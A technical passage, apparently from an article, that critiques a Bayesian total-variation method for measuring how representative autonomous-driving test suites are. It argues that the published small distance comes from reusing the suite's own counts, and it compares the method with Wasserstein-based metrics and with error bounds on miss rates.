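Nobody knows the TOD's exact proportions, so the tester has to estimate them. She starts with a guess yₖ for each cell and gives the whole guess a prior strength n₀, the number of observations she considers it worth. If she then observes cₖ cases in cell k, out of n in total, her estimate becomes

θₖ = (n₀yₖ + cₖ) / (n₀ + n)

This is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of proportions. The distribution is convenient because updating it only requires adding the new observations to the old ones, whether the old ones are real or imaginary.

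Suppose the tester guesses 90% clear, 9% rain and 1% fog, and a log of 100 drives contains 80 in clear weather, 15 in rain and 5 in fog. With a prior strength of 5, her estimate for fog is 5.05 / 105 = 4.8%. With a strength of 20, it is 5.2 / 120 = 4.3%. She may have no good reason to prefer either strength. An imprecise Bayesian method keeps the whole range of estimates, so the distance is also an interval. For a suite that follows her original guess, the distance runs from 0.083 to 0.095.

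The width of this interval reflects only her doubt about how much to trust the guess. It doesn't include chance variation in the log, where five foggy drives out of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 2% to 11%. The full method can represent that variation and allow a range of guesses, but the published example uses one guess and the mean estimates.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate the distance at the lowest and highest prior strength and take these as its limits. The upper limit is correct, but the lower one can be too high. Suppose the log has 10% fog, the guess is 40%, and the suite has 13%. The estimate is 11.4% at a strength of 5 and 15% at a strength of 20, so the distances are 0.016 and 0.02. But at a strength of about 11, the estimate is 13% and the distance is 0.

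The guess can come from earlier operation, experts, traffic surveys or weather archives. Hiller, Kalyagina and Eckstein (2022), in *Creating a Framework for the Representativeness Assessment of Automated Driving Safety Assurance*, combine several data sources for weather and roads. If no information exists, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest equal probabilities for all cells. But the result then depends on how the tester divides the cells. For example, splitting "adverse" weather into rain, fog and snow would raise its share from a half to three-quarters.

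### A suite of 1,600 scenarios

The worked example has the 32 cells described at the start. A small Bayesian network links the five conditions, so that weather and speed depend on the type of road, and traffic depends on the time of day. The suite contains 1,600 artificial scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues oversampled the hard conditions, for example by multiplying the weight of adverse weather by 1.4 and that of night by 1.25.

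The published probabilities and multipliers give these shares:

| Condition | Expected in operation | In the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse weather | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| Urban road | 40.0% | 46.4% |
| Night | 35.0% | 40.2% |
| Heavy traffic | 40.3% | 45.4% |
| Speed up to 50 km/h | 44.0% | 49.3% |

They report a distance of 0.0023 at a prior strength of 10, and an interval from 0.0011 to 0.0045 for strengths from 5 to 20. They conclude that the suite is "highly representative" of the inferred TOD.

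A total variation distance of 0.0023 is hard to reconcile with the table, where the suite has 8.2 percentage points more adverse weather than expected. The distance can't be smaller than the difference for any one condition, so 0.0023 is possible only if the inferred TOD also has adverse weather about 38% of the time.

### Where the small distance comes from

The likely explanation, which the paper doesn't give, is that the suite's own counts served as the observations of the TOD. The estimate then consists of 1,600 scenarios from the suite and a few imaginary observations from the guess. If d is the distance between the suite and the guess, the reported distance must be

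D = d × n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600)

This grows almost in proportion to n₀, and so do the published figures:

| Prior strength | Published distance | Formula with d = 0.366 | Formula with d = 0.106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 | 0.00114 | 0.00033 |
| 10 | 0.00227 | 0.00227 | 0.00066 |
| 20 | 0.00452 | 0.00452 | 0.00131 |

The paper's wording supports this reading, since it attributes the increase to the estimate moving away from the "observed scenario frequencies" and towards the guess.

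The formula matches the published figures to the last digit if d is 0.366, but recalculating d from the printed probabilities and multipliers gives 0.106. The original calculation probably used a different guess or a different suite from the printed ones, or matched up the cells incorrectly. The proportional growth has the same cause in each case.

Chance variation is another reason to doubt that the observations were independent. Even if real operation had exactly the suite's proportions, a log of 1,600 independent drives would typically lie about 0.05 from the suite. Reducing the typical distance to 0.0023 would require a log of almost 900,000 drives.

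The mismatch built into the suite is therefore a distance of about 0.11, which is not small on this scale. A suite with 50 scenarios in every cell, which ignores frequencies altogether, would be only 0.29 from the guess. A suite with all 1,600 scenarios in the most common cell (a clear, fast, lightly used highway by day) would be 0.87 from it. Restricting the comparison to the pedestrian detector's eight cells gives a distance of 0.09.

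Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in their plans for future work. They write that the suite and the estimate of the TOD often come from the same limited data, and that treating them as independent can conceal shared biases. Their example seems to be an extreme case, in which almost all the data are shared. The method is sound if the counts come from a separate source, such as a log of the vehicles' actual operation.

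### Applying the method to images

The 1,600 test cases are descriptions of scenarios, so their cells are known by construction. To apply the method to images, a tester has to assign each one to a cell, and wrong assignments change the measured proportions. If a share e of the images is in the wrong cell, the distance can be wrong by as much as e.

*Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* presents a classifier for ODD attributes with accuracy of up to 96.8% for lane markings and 97.8% for road users. Even an error rate of 3.2% could shift the distance by 0.032, fourteen times the value published for the suite. If the classifier labeled five attributes, each with 97% accuracy and independent errors, it would put only 86% of the images in the right cell.

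She also has to decide what counts as one case. If a foggy scenario lasts a minute and a clear one ten seconds, counting each frame as a case gives the foggy scenario six times as much weight.

### Earlier ways to compare a suite with traffic

Cells are a crude way to describe a quantity like speed. If all the tests run at 49 km/h and all the real traffic at 51 km/h, they fall on opposite sides of the 50 km/h boundary and the total variation distance is 1. If the tests run at 51 km/h and the traffic at 120 km/h, both fall in the same cell and the distance is 0.

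The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far, at least, one distribution has to be moved to turn it into the other. It is 2 km/h in the first case and 69 km/h in the second. In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) used it to compare generated driving scenarios with recorded ones. Their recordings covered 63 hours of driving by 20 people, mostly on highways, and included 1,150 cases in which the car ahead slowed down and 289 in which another car cut in. They described each slowing-down case by 53 numbers: the acceleration of the car ahead at 50 moments, its initial speed, the duration and the time gap. They then condensed these to a few numbers, estimated their joint distribution and drew 10,000 new cases from it.

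They also recognised that a generator could get an excellent score by copying the recordings it was built from. They therefore built it from 80% of the recordings, X, and kept the other 20%, Z, for the comparison. For a generated set G, the score is

M = W(Z, G) + β ( W(Z, G) − W(X, G) )

where W is the Wasserstein distance and lower scores are better. The second term, with β = 0.25, penalises a set that is closer to the recordings it came from than to the held-out ones. For the slowing-down cases, plain copies of the recordings scored 0.967. New cases drawn with four numbers per scenario scored 0.843, the best result, even though their ordinary Wasserstein distance was about the same as that of the copies. A similar separation of data would have exposed the problem in the suite of 1,600 scenarios.

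The Wasserstein distance also requires an arbitrary choice of how many km/h are equivalent to a second of time gap. De Gelder and colleagues scale each quantity by its standard deviation and give the whole acceleration curve the same weight as each of the other three quantities.

Another approach is to correct the proportions instead of only measuring how far off they are. In his dissertation on tuning driver-assistance systems, *Global-optimale, datengetriebene Applikation längs- und querführender Fahrfunktionen* (2025), Langner argues that any road test a company can afford is a biased sample of traffic as a whole. He sorts recorded stretches of driving into sub-scenarios, weights them to match a defined population, and substitutes for missing sub-scenarios.

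### How close is close enough?

None of these measures comes with a threshold for deciding that a suite is representative enough. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) review six main types of measure for driving scenarios. They treat representativeness only as a side topic, closely related to how often a scenario occurs, and call for more research on validating and standardising the measures. In OASISS, developers who don't meet a requirement can argue that their system is safe anyway, so the decision still depends on how someone judges that argument.

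A tester can derive a limit from the claim she wants to make. If she reports the suite's raw miss rate as the rate in operation, her error is at most

D × (p_max − p_min)

where p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest miss rates in any cell. The detector's miss rates range from 1% to 40%. If the suite leaves out fog, D is 0.01 and the error can be up to 0.39 percentage points. In this case it is exactly that, because the suite gives 1.36% instead of 1.75%. To keep the error below 0.1 points, she would need a distance of at most 0.0026. For a system that may fail only once in a million cases, a limit on D obtained this way would usually be too strict to verify, and she would do better to weight the results by cell.

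A large distance isn't necessarily a fault. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes the need to balance everyday driving against safety-critical events when weighting test cases. If a suite deliberately oversamples night and bad weather, its distance from expected operation results from that choice.

The error bound also assumes that the tests in each cell resemble what the system will meet there. Suppose both the suite and the TOD have 1% fog at night, but the suite's fog is always thin and the real fog is often dense. The total variation distance is 0, yet the miss rate measured on the suite is too low. A Wasserstein distance would reflect the difference if the tester had recorded visibility for both, but it would not reflect a difference in something she hadn't measured, such as how many pedestrians wear dark coats.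 She could compare image embeddings instead, but the distance would then depend on which features the network encodes, and a change of camera might affect it more than a change of fog.
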